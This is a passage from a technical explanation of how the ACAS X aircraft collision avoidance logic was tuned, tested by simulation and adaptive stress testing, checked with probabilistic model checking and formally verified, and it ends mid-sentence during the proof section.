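In the first two rows, the prototypes had about fifty times fewer NMACs than TCAS. These encounters favour the optimised logic because they used the same kind of random vertical acceleration as the model behind the table. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos present the head-on encounters as a stress test and warn against treating the results as estimates for real airspace. In the more realistic third row, the prototype had about half as many NMACs as TCAS. It strengthened its advice in 10.7% of those encounters, compared with 1.2% for TCAS.

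The 2012 article by Kochenderfer and colleagues reports similar results for a later version, with 47% less collision risk than TCAS and 40% fewer alerts. But it issued 38% more advisories during approaches to parallel runways. The optimisation model did not include these approaches, so the system could not distinguish a planned approach beside another aircraft from a developing conflict.

### Fifteen months of tuning

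By 2013, the designers had spent fifteen months adjusting the cost function of ACAS Xa. In each of nine rounds, they computed a new table, simulated it alongside TCAS, listed what they disliked and changed the costs. Holland and colleagues describe measures of collision risk, disruption to normal traffic, and the acceptability of the advice to pilots. To judge acceptability, the team also examined hundreds of encounters by hand.

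In the first round, the system reversed its advice nearly five times as often as TCAS. In one encounter, it reversed ten times in 21 seconds and still failed to resolve the conflict. The team raised the cost of a first reversal and made the cost of any further reversal infinite, which forbids a second reversal even where one would prevent a collision. After tuning, ACAS Xa had about two thirds fewer reversals than TCAS.

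The first three rounds also produced fewer alerts than TCAS but more orders to climb or descend. To correct this, the team raised the general alert cost and added a cost that grew with the difference between the current and the advised vertical rate. The system then issued "level off" more often, which many pilots already intended to do. Altitude crossings fell from 54% above the TCAS level in the first round to 53% below it in the last.

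In the final round, the risk ratio (the probability of a near mid-air collision with the system divided by the probability without it) was 1.48%, compared with 3.60% for TCAS. Orders to climb or descend fell by 28%. The paper gives the reduction in all alerts as 50% in one place and 59% in another.

The alert figures come from replaying more than 100,000 recorded encounters. According to the 2012 article, TCAS had alerted in all of them. They can therefore show which unnecessary TCAS alerts ACAS Xa avoids, but they leave out encounters in which only ACAS Xa would alert, so the reported reduction in alerts may be too large. The team also tuned the system on these encounters, and the article does not mention a separate set held back for the final comparison.

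If designers adjust the weights until the simulations look right, the safety requirement may lie more in their judgement than in the cost function. Holland and colleagues treat this judgement as part of the method. Experts decide which behaviour is acceptable, and the optimisation computes how to achieve it across millions of states. When a reviewer finds bad advice in one encounter, the team describes the problem in general terms and checks for it automatically in all the others. The designers also planned to reduce manual tuning by automatically adjusting the costs to meet agreed goals.

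On this view, the requirements are the performance measures, and the weights are settings for meeting them. This is reasonable, but it means that the weights should not be read as moral or economic values. A reversal cost of 0.01 does not mean that anyone considers a hundred reversals as bad as one NMAC. To learn what the system is supposed to do, a reader has to examine the measures, the encounters and the experts' reasons as well as the cost function.

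Applying the measures also takes judgement. The paper says that ACAS X had to match or beat TCAS on every measure, but the final version strengthened its advice 6% more often than TCAS did. The designers reasonably accepted this exception because the system starts with the least disruptive advisory that seems safe and strengthens it only if necessary.

In their 2010 study, Kochenderfer and colleagues anticipated that engineers might not be able to understand the optimised logic by reading it, so regulators would also need confidence in the method that produced it before certifying the system. Tuning makes that confidence harder to establish, because the method then includes many human decisions about which results were good enough.

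Designers who used deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns a policy by trial and error in simulated encounters, would still have to choose the rewards. If these did not penalise repeated reversals, a trained network could also reverse its advice ten times in one encounter. The method needs no grid, so designers could include the horizontal geometry and several intruders directly. But they would lose the exact solution that dynamic programming finds for the discretised model, and training could produce a poor policy.

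## Testing ACAS Xa in simulated encounters, and searching for its failures

A computed policy is optimal only for the model it was computed from, so its designers have to test it on a different one. For example, the early prototypes' advantage over TCAS shrank sharply when the test encounters came from radar recordings instead of the random-motion model used to compute the table.

The test model can also be much more detailed. Each new variable multiplies the size of a logic table, but a simulator only computes what happens next in one encounter. It can include turns, speed changes, sensor errors and the complete onboard software, with the online costs and coordination messages that the table leaves out.

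### Encounter models

An encounter model is a statistical model that generates realistic close encounters between aircraft. MIT Lincoln Laboratory built the ones for ACAS X from nine months of radar tracks covering much of the continental United States. According to Katz and colleagues, researchers pick out the encounters in the raw tracks, extract variables such as altitude and speed, and fit a probability distribution to all the variables together. Fitting each variable separately would lose the connections between them, such as the tendency of aircraft to fly faster at high altitude.

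A full joint distribution would need far too much data. Ten variables with five possible values each have almost ten million combinations, most of which would never appear in the recordings. A Bayesian network makes the problem manageable by letting each variable depend directly on only a few others, called its parents:

$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n) = \prod_{i} P(x_i \mid \text{parents of } x_i).$$

If no variable has more than two parents, ten tables of at most 125 entries each are enough. Standard algorithms can learn from the data which variables depend on which.

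An encounter model often has two of these networks. The simulator draws the starting state of both aircraft from the first. The second, a dynamic Bayesian network, gives the probabilities for the next time step based on the current values, and the simulator applies it at each step until the encounter ends.

Encounter models can be correlated or uncorrelated. When both aircraft are in contact with air traffic control, a controller may have turned one because of the other, so a correlated model generates the two paths jointly. Aircraft flying under visual rules have no controller coordinating them, so an uncorrelated model draws each path independently and then combines them. Researchers have built uncorrelated models for small drones, air ambulance helicopters, gliders and balloons, among others. When a new kind of aircraft has too little flight data, researchers have to rely on expert judgement.

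The results are only as reliable as these encounter models. Nine months of American traffic may not represent traffic in other countries or under later procedures, so Holland and colleagues also used a European encounter model. Few NMACs can appear in the recordings because they are so rare, and the model must therefore generate most of its dangerous encounters from the statistics of harmless ones.

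### The risk ratio

The main safety measure is the risk ratio, the probability of an NMAC with the system divided by the probability without it. A ratio below 1 means the system prevents more NMACs than it causes. An NMAC is unresolved if it occurs both with and without the system, and induced if it occurs only because the system intervened. As a worked example, the percentages that Holland and colleagues measured in 2013 can be applied to a set of simulated encounters that produces 10,000 NMACs when no aircraft carries a collision avoidance system.

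| | Unresolved | Induced | Total | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No system | 10,000 | 0 | 10,000 | 100% |
| TCAS | 198 | 162 | 360 | 3.60% |
| ACAS X prototype | 67 | 81 | 148 | 1.48% |

(The paper prints 1.90% for the unresolved share under TCAS. The value 1.98%, used here, fits both the printed total and the printed improvement of 66%.)

Induced NMACs make up 45% of the total for TCAS and 55% for the prototype. The prototype induced only half as many as TCAS, but they are a larger share of its total because it reduced unresolved NMACs by an even larger fraction. Analysts usually give induced NMACs more attention.

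A risk ratio depends heavily on which aircraft carry the system and how the pilots respond. As quoted earlier, TCAS reduces risk by a factor of about 8 with one aircraft equipped and 62 with both. These reductions correspond to risk ratios of 12.5% and 1.6%, but the second figure assumes that both crews follow their advisories. According to FAA figures from 2025 reported by The Air Current, an aviation news outlet, 65% of pilots comply with advisories to climb and 70% with advisories to descend.

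A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose that both aircraft carry TCAS, that each crew independently follows its advice with probability 0.7, and that a crew that ignores the advice is no safer than one without the system. Both crews comply with probability 0.49, exactly one with probability 0.42, and neither with probability 0.09. The risk ratio is then

$$\frac{0.49}{62} + \frac{0.42}{8} + 0.09 \approx 0.15,$$

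and the reduction falls from a factor of 62 to a factor of less than 7. The true effect is probably smaller, since crews have more reason to ignore an advisory when they can see that the other aircraft will miss them. Still, the calculation suggests that better compliance could do more for safety than a better table, and it is one reason why designers care so much about unnecessary alerts.

### Measuring alerts

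The remaining measures concern alerts and how pilots and controllers experience them. Holland and colleagues divide them into two groups.

- **Operational suitability** covers the overall alert rate and the rate of disruptive alerts, which require a large change of vertical speed. The team also counted alerts separately for particular procedures, such as approaches to parallel runways, and by airport, altitude and type of operator.
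- **Pilot acceptability** covers reversals, altitude crossings, strengthened advisories, and the timing, duration and sequence of alerts.

For most of these measures, the team replayed recorded TCAS alerts from 21 busy terminal areas. About half of the alerts occurred when an aircraft flying under visual rules passed 500 feet above or below another, which is normal and legal. If both aircraft are level and approaching head-on with this separation, TCAS always alerts and the tuned ACAS X prototype does not. This change explains much of the prototype's lower alert rate.

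*Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) reports results from an FAA presentation for a later version of ACAS Xa. The first three rows show the probability of an NMAC per encounter, and the others show counts.

| Measure | Encounters simulated | TCAS II version 7.1 | ACAS Xa | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NMAC probability, US correlated model | 5,956,128 | 0.000218 | 0.000174 | 20% |
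| NMAC probability, SAVAL encounters | 75,173,906 | 0.000436 | 0.000363 | 17% |
| NMAC probability, SA01 encounters | 100,000 | 0.0411 | 0.0187 | 54% |
| Alerts, counted by aircraft | 293,101 | 252,656 | 121,267 | 52% |
| Corrective alerts, level flight 500 ft apart | 175,184 | 14,912 | 9,919 | 33% |
| Altitude crossings | 293,101 | 3,196 | 1,582 | 51% |
| Reversals | 293,101 | 1,029 | 556 | 46% |

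The third row covers a known weakness of TCAS, the reversal problem called SA01, which version 7.1 addressed. The first two rows are a better guide to ordinary traffic. They show a much smaller safety gain than the 59% reported in 2013, and ICAO also gives a figure of about 20%. It is unclear why the gain shrank, because the designers changed the logic between the two studies and the assumptions about pilots and sensors may have changed too. By these later figures, ACAS Xa's main advantage over TCAS is that it alerts about half as often while being somewhat safer.

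### Why rare events defeat plain simulation

The simplest way to estimate an NMAC probability $p$ is Monte Carlo simulation, which draws $n$ encounters at random from the model and counts the NMACs. The relative standard error of the estimate is about $1/\sqrt{np}$, so an error of 10% requires about 100 NMACs. For ACAS Xa in the US model, $p$ is 0.000174, so this takes about 570,000 encounters. Showing a 20% difference between two systems at three standard errors takes more, about 1.9 million independent encounters for each system. Running both systems on identical encounters, as Holland and colleagues did, reduces this number because much of the random variation cancels out.

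Katz and colleagues give the example of an NMAC probability of one in a billion. After a billion simulated encounters, there would be a 37% chance of seeing no NMAC. An estimate accurate to 10% would take 100 billion encounters, or more than three years at a thousand per second, and the designers would have to repeat the simulations each time they changed the logic.

Importance sampling makes dangerous encounters more common in the simulation and corrects for this afterwards. If the model gives encounter $x$ the probability $p(x)$ and the simulator draws it with probability $q(x)$ instead, each NMAC counts as $p(x)/q(x)$ of an NMAC:

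$$\hat{P}(\text{NMAC}) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[x_i \text{ is an NMAC}]\, \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}.$$

The hand-worked example shows how much this method can reduce the number of runs. Suppose the ownship starts at the intruder's altitude and climbs at each of ten steps. It collides only if the noise is −1 every time, which has a probability of $0.25^{10}$, or about one in a million. Plain simulation would need about 105 million runs to estimate this probability with an error of 10%. If the simulator instead draws −1 with probability 0.8, about 11% of runs end in a collision. Weighting each collision by $(0.25/0.8)^{10}$, or about 0.000009, corrects for the changed probability, and about 830 runs then give the same accuracy.

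Choosing $q$ is difficult. Suppose a software fault also caused a collision whenever the noise was +1 ten times in a row, doubling the true risk. If the simulator draws +1 with probability 0.1, 830 runs would almost certainly miss all of these added collisions. The estimate would look precise but would be only half the true risk.

The cross-entropy method finds a suitable $q$ in rounds. It simulates encounters, keeps those that came closest to an NMAC, fits a new distribution to them, and repeats. In the ten-step example, the average run ends ten units above the intruder, and about 13% end at most seven units above it. In those runs the noise is −1 about 46% of the time, compared with 25% overall. The next round would draw −1 with probability 0.46, and its closest runs would end even closer to the intruder. From the second round on, the fit has to weight each run by $p(x)/q(x)$, because the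 runs no longer come from the original model. The method can still converge on one kind of failure and miss another, because it fits each new distribution only to runs it has already simulated.

### Turning the search for failures into a decision problem

These methods estimate how often a system fails. Designers also want to know how it fails, and especially which failures are most likely. Some failures are always possible, since another aircraft can swerve into the ownship at the last moment, but a designer learns little from a failure that requires such implausible flying.

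Adaptive stress testing, the method of Lee and colleagues, treats this search as a second sequential decision problem. The collision avoidance system is now part of the environment. The decision-maker is a search algorithm that chooses the disturbances, such as how the pilots climb and turn, and tries to bring about an NMAC. If $x_t$ is the disturbance at step $t$ and $s_t$ the state of the simulation, the goal is to

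$$\text{maximise } \prod_{t} p(x_t \mid s_t) \quad \text{subject to the encounter ending in an NMAC.}$$

The algorithm receives the following reward:

$$R = \begin{cases} R_E & \text{if the encounter ends in an NMAC} \\ -d & \text{if it ends without one} \\ \log p(x \mid s) & \text{at every earlier step.} \end{cases}$$

Here $d$ is the distance between the aircraft at their closest point. The algorithm uses it to rank encounters without an NMAC by how close they came to one, so it can improve before it has found any. The logarithms turn the product of probabilities into a sum, because reinforcement learning maximises a sum of rewards. The reward $R_E$ is the same for every NMAC, so once the algorithm has found one, it can increase its total only by finding a more likely one.

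The four-step encounter from the hand-worked example is a small test case. With an alert cost of 0.01, the best policy waits at the first step and then alerts whenever the ownship is within one unit of the intruder. If the policy chooses to climb when both directions are equally good, the only noise sequence that causes a collision is 0, −1, −1, −1. The aircraft stay level for one step, then the system orders a climb and the noise cancels it three times. The policy's collision risk is therefore 0.5 × 0.25³ = 0.0078.

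The same example shows why $R_E$ must be large enough. The logarithms for the collision add up to −4.85. If the noise is zero at every step, the ownship ends two units above the intruder, the logarithms add up to −2.77, and the total reward is −4.77. With $R_E = 0$, the algorithm would rank this harmless encounter above the collision.

### Searching software that hides its state

The toy encounter has only 81 possible noise sequences, so a computer can check them all. The aircraft simulator has continuous disturbances and runs for up to 50 steps, which gives too many possible sequences to enumerate. The search algorithm also can't read or set the internal state of the ACAS X prototypes, because the FAA supplied them as compiled programs.

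Lee and colleagues get around this by letting the algorithm choose random seeds instead of disturbances. A seed is a number that fixes the output of a random number generator, so the same sequence of seeds always produces the same encounter. The algorithm can return to an earlier point in an encounter by restarting the simulation and replaying the seeds that led there. The simulator only has to output the probability density of each step, whether an NMAC has occurred, and the miss distance.

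The algorithm is a form of Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of the seed sequences it has tried. At a point that it has visited $N$ times, it first checks how many different seeds it has tried there. If the number is below $kN^{\alpha}$, it tries a new one. Otherwise it returns to the seed $x$ with the highest value of

$$Q(x) + c\sqrt{\frac{\log N}{N(x)}},$$

where $Q(x)$ is the average total reward obtained after choosing $x$, and $N(x)$ is the number of times it has chosen $x$. The second term favours seeds that it has tried less often. When the search reaches a point that is not yet in the tree, it adds the point, finishes the encounter with random seeds, and uses the result to update the averages along the path.

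There are so many possible seeds that, without a limit on new ones, the algorithm could keep trying new seeds and never return to a promising one. With the paper's settings, $k = 0.5$ and $\alpha = 0.85$, the limit at the starting point is about 25 seeds after 100 simulations and about 320 after 2,000. The algorithm also stores the best complete encounter it has seen, since this often comes from a random finish and would otherwise be lost.

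### The failures it found

The first experiment used 100 starting positions drawn from the US correlated model and ran 2,000 simulations from each. Both aircraft carried the same ACAS Xa prototype. The sensors had no errors, and every pilot obeyed a first advisory after exactly five seconds and any later one after three. The algorithm controlled only what the pilots chose to do themselves, which during an advisory meant their turns and changes of speed.

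It found an NMAC from 18 of the 100 starting positions. Lee and colleagues sorted these failures by hand:

- **Crossing during the pilot's delay.** The system orders a climb, but before the pilot responds, the two aircraft cross in altitude. The pilot then climbs towards the intruder from below. In one such encounter the system reversed its advice, but the pilot's three-second delay made the reversal too late.
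- **Fast turns combined with fast climbs or descents.** In one case, an aircraft turned at about one and a half times the standard rate while the other was descending quickly. The turn brought the aircraft together sooner than the system could expect.
- **Moving against the advisory.** The pilot manoeuvres in the wrong direction during the delay and only then complies. The prototype resolved most encounters of this kind, and the failures usually needed a very aggressive manoeuvre.
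- **Sudden manoeuvres.** Two aircraft are about to pass safely in level flight when one accelerates vertically towards the other, leaving no time for any advice to work.

Most of the failures had several causes. In the crossing encounter just described, the two aircraft also turned towards each other, which shortened the time available.

Lee and colleagues judge these failures very unlikely in practice. The sudden manoeuvres are probably even rarer than in the model, because a real crew would already have received a traffic alert, and the simulator does not include the effect of these alerts. Designers could make the system alert earlier as a precaution, but it would then alert in many more encounters that need no action.

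A second experiment placed three aircraft on a circle, all flying towards its centre. The algorithm found NMACs from 25 of 100 starting positions, with only 1,000 simulations each. The most important of these failures comes from the coordination messages, which aircraft exchange in pairs. For example, A and B may agree that A will pass above B, B and C that B will pass above C, and C and A that C will pass above A. Each agreement is sensible alone, but the three cannot all be carried out, because each aircraft has one message forbidding it to climb and another forbidding it to descend.

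If only one aircraft receives conflicting messages, it stays level and the others go around it. If all three do, the system gives them the same vertical rate, and they meet. The developers already knew of this problem, which TCAS shares, and both teams were working on it. The logic table could not have revealed the problem, because the table covers only one intruder at a time.

### Comparing ACAS X with TCAS

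Designers replacing an old system particularly want to find encounters that only the new one fails to resolve. Lee and colleagues search for these by running two simulators with the same seeds, one with each system. The reward is higher when the new system has an NMAC or a near miss, and lower when the old one does. The two simulations receive the same disturbances until the systems give different advice, after which the aircraft follow different paths.

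The researchers searched 2,700 starting positions in each direction and kept the ten best encounters from each. The ACAS X version was the same as in the table of operational results.

| Encounters sought | NMACs found | Starting positions they came from |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS X fails, TCAS does not | 28 | 10 |
| TCAS fails, ACAS X does not | 39 | 22 |

Lee and colleagues find it reassuring that the search found 39% more failures for TCAS, which agrees with the results of random simulation. But encounters from the same starting position may be nearly identical, so the last column is the better comparison. The difference there, between 10 and 22, is suggestive, but chance alone would produce one at least this large about one time in twenty.

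The counts also don't measure risk, because they don't account for how likely each failure is. The paper gives the probability density of the disturbances for seven of these encounters. The highest by far is 0.00027, for an ACAS X failure in which one aircraft turns while climbing at more than 4,800 feet per minute. None of the four published TCAS failures has a density above 10⁻⁸. Densities for encounters of different lengths are only roughly comparable, and seven examples are too few to rank the systems.

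The examples are more useful for understanding how the two systems differ. ACAS X waits longer before alerting, which avoids many unnecessary alerts but leaves too little time when aircraft are climbing or descending very fast. In two of the three published ACAS X failures, TCAS resolved the conflict by alerting earlier. In the third, TCAS gave no advice and the aircraft missed each other. ACAS X advised both aircraft to level off, but too late to stop them from crossing, and then strengthened its advice in a direction that brought them back together.

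Several of the TCAS failures involve badly timed reversals. In one, two aircraft approached almost head-on at the same altitude. TCAS issued its first advisories just as they crossed, so obeying them brought the aircraft closer. It then reversed the advisories, but the pilots took time to respond, so the aircraft crossed twice more and had an NMAC on the third crossing. ACAS X alerted slightly earlier and kept to its first decision. Lee and colleagues think its better tracking of the intruder's vertical speed may have helped.

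### What an unsuccessful search proves

The algorithm found no NMAC from 82 of the 100 starting positions in the first experiment, but NMACs may still have been possible from those positions. In theory, the search approaches the best answer as the number of simulations grows without limit, but 2,000 simulations of a 50-step encounter cover a tiny part of the possibilities.

Random simulation is worse than adaptive stress testing at finding failures, but it can bound their probability when it finds none. If 100,000 random encounters produce no NMAC, the probability of one per encounter under the model is below about 3 in 100,000, with 95% confidence. Adaptive stress testing offers no such bound because it does not draw its encounters at random from the model. Lee and colleagues found that the tree search produced more NMACs the longer it ran from the 100 starting positions, while random simulation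 produced none with the same computing time on a laptop.

The search also covers only the disturbances that the researchers allowed. It could not have found a failure caused by a faulty altitude reading or by a pilot who ignored the advice, because the simulated sensors were perfect and the pilots always complied. When a search finds a failure, that failure definitely occurs in that simulator, and anyone with the seeds can replay the encounter. To show that no failure exists, researchers need a mathematical proof, which usually requires a simpler model.

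### Flight tests and approval

Flight tests check whether the simulations resemble reality. Katz and colleagues report that the ACAS Xa team flew 279 scripted encounters in two main test campaigns. These flights could not measure collision risk, because the aircraft had to stay safely apart and there were far too few encounters. At the NMAC probability in the US model, 279 encounters would produce about 0.05 NMACs on average. The team used the flights to check and correct its simulation tools, collect pilots' opinions of the alerts, and find faults.

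In a later operational evaluation, ACAS Xa flew across the United States for nine months in unscripted traffic. The flights showed that the traffic-alert logic needed changes and the tracking software needed further adjustment. The equivalent trial of TCAS had led its designers to raise the altitude below which the system gives no advisories.

Approval then takes several steps. Committees of regulators, manufacturers, airlines, pilots and controllers first agree on a technical standard. RTCA, the American standards body, accepted ACAS X in September 2018, and its current standard for ACAS Xa is DO-385A. The standard includes the logic as Julia code, so manufacturers do not have to translate a long set of rules into software. EUROCAE (2023), the European counterpart, describes the same algorithms in a separate volume of its standard, at a level that lets manufacturers implement them in other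 programming languages.

Since 2020, the FAA's Technical Standard Order TSO-C219 has set the requirements that ACAS Xa and Xo equipment must meet. A manufacturer still needs approval for its own product and a certificate for installing it on each type of aircraft.

This last stage has barely begun. In early 2026, The Air Current reported that the FAA had not yet certified any commercial ACAS X product for aeroplanes, although it had stopped accepting applications for new TCAS designs in 2022. AIN's *KDCA Crash Places Spotlight on Collision Avoidance* (June 2026) likewise says that ACAS Xa is not yet in use in Europe. The International Federation of Airworthiness states that the system is already replacing TCAS II on commercial aircraft, but this is probably a mistake, because the other two reports are more specific and AIN's draws on an interview with a manufacturer.

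That manufacturer, ACSS, told AIN that it expects ACAS Xa to enter use between 2035 and 2040 unless lawmakers intervene. American rules will require it only on aeroplanes with an entirely new type certificate, which a new version of an existing airliner does not need. ACSS is working first on the versions for drones and helicopters, which it hopes to certify in 2027 and around 2029.

Congress could speed this up. The House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's *ANS to HR. 7613 Section by Section* (2026) describes a bill that would require aircraft that must now carry TCAS to upgrade to ACAS Xa. In November, *Lawmakers Reach Deal on ADS-B In Mandate* (Walsh, 2026) reported that House and Senate negotiators had agreed on a related requirement for equipment that receives other aircraft's broadcast positions, but were still negotiating the military provisions.

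## Model checking and mathematical proof applied to ACAS X prototypes

Two groups of researchers went beyond simulation by working through every state in an ACAS X table. In *Analyzing the Next Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2014), von Essen and Giannakopoulou of NASA's Ames Research Center calculated the probability of an NMAC and of several kinds of bad advice. A group from Carnegie Mellon University and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory instead tried to prove that an aircraft cannot have an NMAC if its pilot obeys the advisory. Calculating the probabilities requires knowing how often pilots take each action, while the proof requires only limits on what they can do.

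### From a policy to probabilities

A Markov decision process leaves the choice of action open. Once designers have computed a table, each state has a single action, and only the random movements remain. The result is a Markov chain, in which every state leads to others with known probabilities. Let $P_n(s)$ be the probability of an NMAC from state $s$ with $n$ seconds left, and let $\pi_n(s)$ be the advisory that the table gives there. Then

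$$P_n(s) = \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s, \pi_n(s))\, P_{n-1}(s').$$

This is the Bellman equation without the minimum or the costs of alerting. The computer sets $P_0$ to 1 for an NMAC and 0 otherwise, then works backwards as before.

In the hand-worked example with an alert cost of 0.01, the probability of a collision from $h = 0$ is 0.25 with one step left, 0.0625 with two and 0.0156 with three. With four steps left, the policy waits, which leaves the aircraft at the same altitude half the time, so the probability is 0.0078.

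The same method works for events that the cost function does not include, such as a split advisory, in which the system alerts, withdraws the alert and then alerts again. In the example this happens when the ownship reaches $h = 2$, the policy stops alerting, and the noise brings the ownship back to $h = 1$. Starting from $h = 0$ with four steps left, the probability of a split advisory is 3/32, or about 9%. The optimisation cannot discourage split advisories because the state does not record whether the system has alerted before. A checker can add that record to its own copy of the model without enlarging the table on the aircraft.

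Von Essen and Giannakopoulou write such events in PCTL (probabilistic computation tree logic), a notation for the probability that something will happen at some point. Programs that evaluate PCTL formulas already existed, but the best known, PRISM, could not express the interpolation between grid points. PRISM loaded a simplified version of the model, but the researchers gave up after it had spent ten minutes preparing the analysis.

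They wrote their own program. Because the values for $n$ seconds in the countdown depend only on those for $n-1$, the program keeps the values for one second in memory instead of forty. It also recalculates the transition probabilities as needed instead of storing them. It ran about nine times as fast on twelve processor cores as on one. The program could handle versions of the model with more than 500 million states, compared with 4.8 million in the original.

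### Late pilots, missing alerts and split advisories

The researchers had no access to the current ACAS X, so they rebuilt the prototype from the 2011 report, with pilots who respond after a random delay. The modeled encounters begin 40 seconds before the aircraft meet, at altitudes that make a collision likely.

From the worst starting state, the probability of an NMAC is 0.00069. If the pilot always responds immediately, the highest probability from any starting state is 0.000000023, about 30,000 times lower. Almost all NMACs in this model therefore involve a pilot who responds late or not at all. Estimating the smaller probability to within 10% by plain simulation would take about four billion encounters.

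The program can also show the most likely way for an event to happen. In one NMAC with an obedient pilot, the ownship starts 1,000 feet below the intruder and climbs at 2,500 feet per minute, which would take it safely past. The intruder then starts to climb too. With about 15 seconds left and the ownship 50 feet above, the system issues a descent advisory just as the intruder's climb begins to slow, and the aircraft end up 100 feet apart. von Essen and Giannakopoulou find it encouraging that the intruder has to change its climb twice, at exactly the wrong times.

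They also examined the gap in the alerts just before a collision. If both aircraft are level and within 100 feet of each other vertically, the prototype gives no advisory during roughly the last 12 seconds. The researchers calculated the probability of ever reaching a state where the prototype gives no advisory although the chance of an NMAC exceeds 10%. They consider this improbable, since the probability is at most 0.3% from any starting state. But 0.3% is over four times the highest NMAC probability, and more than a tenth of these cases end in an NMAC, so such states could account for a large share of the remaining NMACs.

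A main cause of split advisories was that the pilot had not followed the first advisory, but they can also happen when the pilot complies. In one example, the ownship is descending at 2,500 feet per minute towards a level intruder 830 feet below. The intruder starts to descend and the system orders a climb. Two seconds later, the intruder levels off and the system withdraws the order. After another second, the system orders a descent, which it soon strengthens.

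If the system withdraws a climb advisory and issues a descent advisory a second later, the pilot experiences a reversal, but the cost function does not count it as one. With the weights of the head-on prototype, a direct reversal costs 0.01. The split version costs 0.0099, which is 0.01 for the new alert minus a reward of 0.0001 for the second without an advisory. The researchers suggest that this small difference may encourage split advisories.

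### How the grid changes the answer

The checker's probabilities are approximate because it uses a grid. To measure the error, von Essen and Giannakopoulou simulated 38.8 million encounters with the same equations but no grid for the aircraft's motion. The NMAC probability was between 2.48 and 2.58 per 10,000 encounters, with 95% confidence. For the same table, the checker gave 4.85 with grid altitudes 50 feet apart, which is about 90% too high, and 2.90 with altitudes 10 feet apart, which is about 15% too high. Overestimating the risk is the safer error, but the grid is not guaranteed to err in that direction.

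The researchers also computed new tables on finer grids while keeping the original weights. The new tables had a lower expected cost, as they should, but they led to more NMACs because the optimisation had used the extra precision to reduce alerts. Weights that give an acceptable balance on one grid may therefore give a worse one on another.

The researchers instead let an algorithm choose the weights. A designer sets limits on quantities such as NMACs, alerts and reversals, and the algorithm tries different weights until it finds a policy that meets all the limits or proves that none does. This resembles the third objective in the hand-worked example, with a cap on every quantity. The search takes exponential time in the worst case, but in these experiments it needed little more than a hundred policies.

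The next table compares the original logic with one that the algorithm found on a grid with 50-foot steps.

| Logic | Altitude steps used for checking | NMACs per 10,000 encounters | Alerts per encounter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50 ft | 4.85 | 0.6310 |
| New weights and finer grid | 50 ft | 4.19 | 0.6306 |
| Original | 10 ft | 2.90 | 0.6245 |
| New weights and finer grid | 10 ft | 2.31 | 0.6308 |

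On the 50-foot grid, the new logic is safer and alerts less often. On the 10-foot grid, it is still safer but alerts slightly more often. The algorithm had satisfied its limits only on the grid it was using. The researchers recommend making the final comparison between tables in simulation, and adding altitude steps before vertical-rate steps when memory is limited.

### Errors that a shared model hides

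A checker that uses the optimiser's model covers every starting state, including those that lead to very rare events, and can evaluate requirements that the designers did not include in the costs. It can also reveal mistakes in the program that computed the table, because both calculations should give the same expected cost.

But if the model is wrong about how aircraft fly, the checker's results will contain the same error. One example is the prototype's assumption that each second's acceleration is independent of the previous second's. The four-step hand-worked example makes the same assumption about its noise, and its optimal policy leads to a collision only after the noise sequence 0, −1, −1, −1, which has probability 0.0078. Suppose that in reality a drift, once begun, continues in the same direction with probability 0.75 at each step. The probability of a collision is then 0.5 × 0.25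 × 0.75² = 0.070, nine times the 0.0078 that a checker using the optimiser's noise model would still compute.

A model checker could use probability intervals instead of exact probabilities, as in the robust MDPs described earlier, but it would still need the right list of possible movements. A proof about continuous flight paths needs neither the grid nor the probabilities, but it relies on other assumptions.

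### A safe region for one climb advisory

*Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2015) models the encounter as a hybrid system, which combines continuous motion, described by differential equations, with decisions at separate moments. In this model, the aircraft move continuously, while ACAS X issues advisories and the pilot changes the vertical acceleration.

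The model assumes that the intruder flies in a straight line at constant speed, and that the ownship changes only its vertical speed. It also assumes that ACAS X has exact measurements of both aircraft's positions and velocities. For each advisory, the researchers work out a safe region, a set of intruder positions from which no NMAC can occur as long as the ownship's pilot follows the advisory.

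Consider an order to climb at a rate of at least $u$. The ownship has vertical rate $v$, and the pilot takes $d$ seconds to respond. During the delay the pilot might even accelerate downward, by at most $b$. At the end of the delay, the ownship's lowest possible altitude relative to its starting point, and its vertical rate there, are

$$z_d = vd - \tfrac12 b d^2, \qquad v_d = v - bd.$$

The pilot then accelerates upward by at least $a$. Until the ownship reaches the rate $u$, its lowest possible altitude $t$ seconds after the advisory is

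$$z(t) = z_d + v_d(t-d) + \tfrac12 a (t-d)^2,$$

and after that it is

$$z(t) = z_d + u(t-d) - \frac{(u-v_d)^2}{2a}.$$

The last term is the altitude lost because the ownship takes time to reach $u$. A pilot who climbs harder or faster than required stays above this path.

Suppose the intruder starts at altitude $h$ relative to the ownship and flies level. If the horizontal distance is $r$ and the closing speed is $v_r$, the aircraft are within 500 feet horizontally from time $(r-500)/v_r$ to time $(r+500)/v_r$. The advisory is safe if $z(t) > h + 100$ throughout that period. If the intruder climbs or descends steadily, the same formulas work with $v$ and $u$ measured relative to the intruder.

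For a numerical case, take two level aircraft at the same altitude and an order to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second. ACAS X assumes an acceleration of a quarter of g, about 8.04 feet per second squared. If the pilot stays level for five seconds and then obeys, the lowest path is

$$z(t) = 25(t-5) - \frac{25^2}{2 \times 8.04} \approx 25(t-5) - 39.$$

This exceeds 100 feet after about 10.6 seconds, so at a closing speed of 800 feet per second, the system must issue the order when the aircraft are at least 8,900 feet apart.

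The assumed delay matters a great deal. The table shows how many seconds must remain before the aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally.

| Pilot's behaviour before responding | No delay | 3-second delay | 5-second delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays level | 5.6 | 8.6 | 10.6 |
| Accelerates downward at one third of g | 5.6 | 17.1 | 29.7 |

In the bottom right case, the pilot is descending at about 3,200 feet per minute before starting to obey the order to climb. The guarantee also covers this pilot, but only if the advisory comes almost 20 seconds earlier than a pilot who stays level would need it.

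### How the proof works

The formulas above follow one path, but an obedient pilot can fly infinitely many. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, describe the whole encounter as a small program $\alpha$ that repeats three steps. ACAS X keeps its advisory or chooses another that passes the safety test, the pilot chooses any acceleration that complies, and the aircraft fly on for any length of time. The theorem has the form

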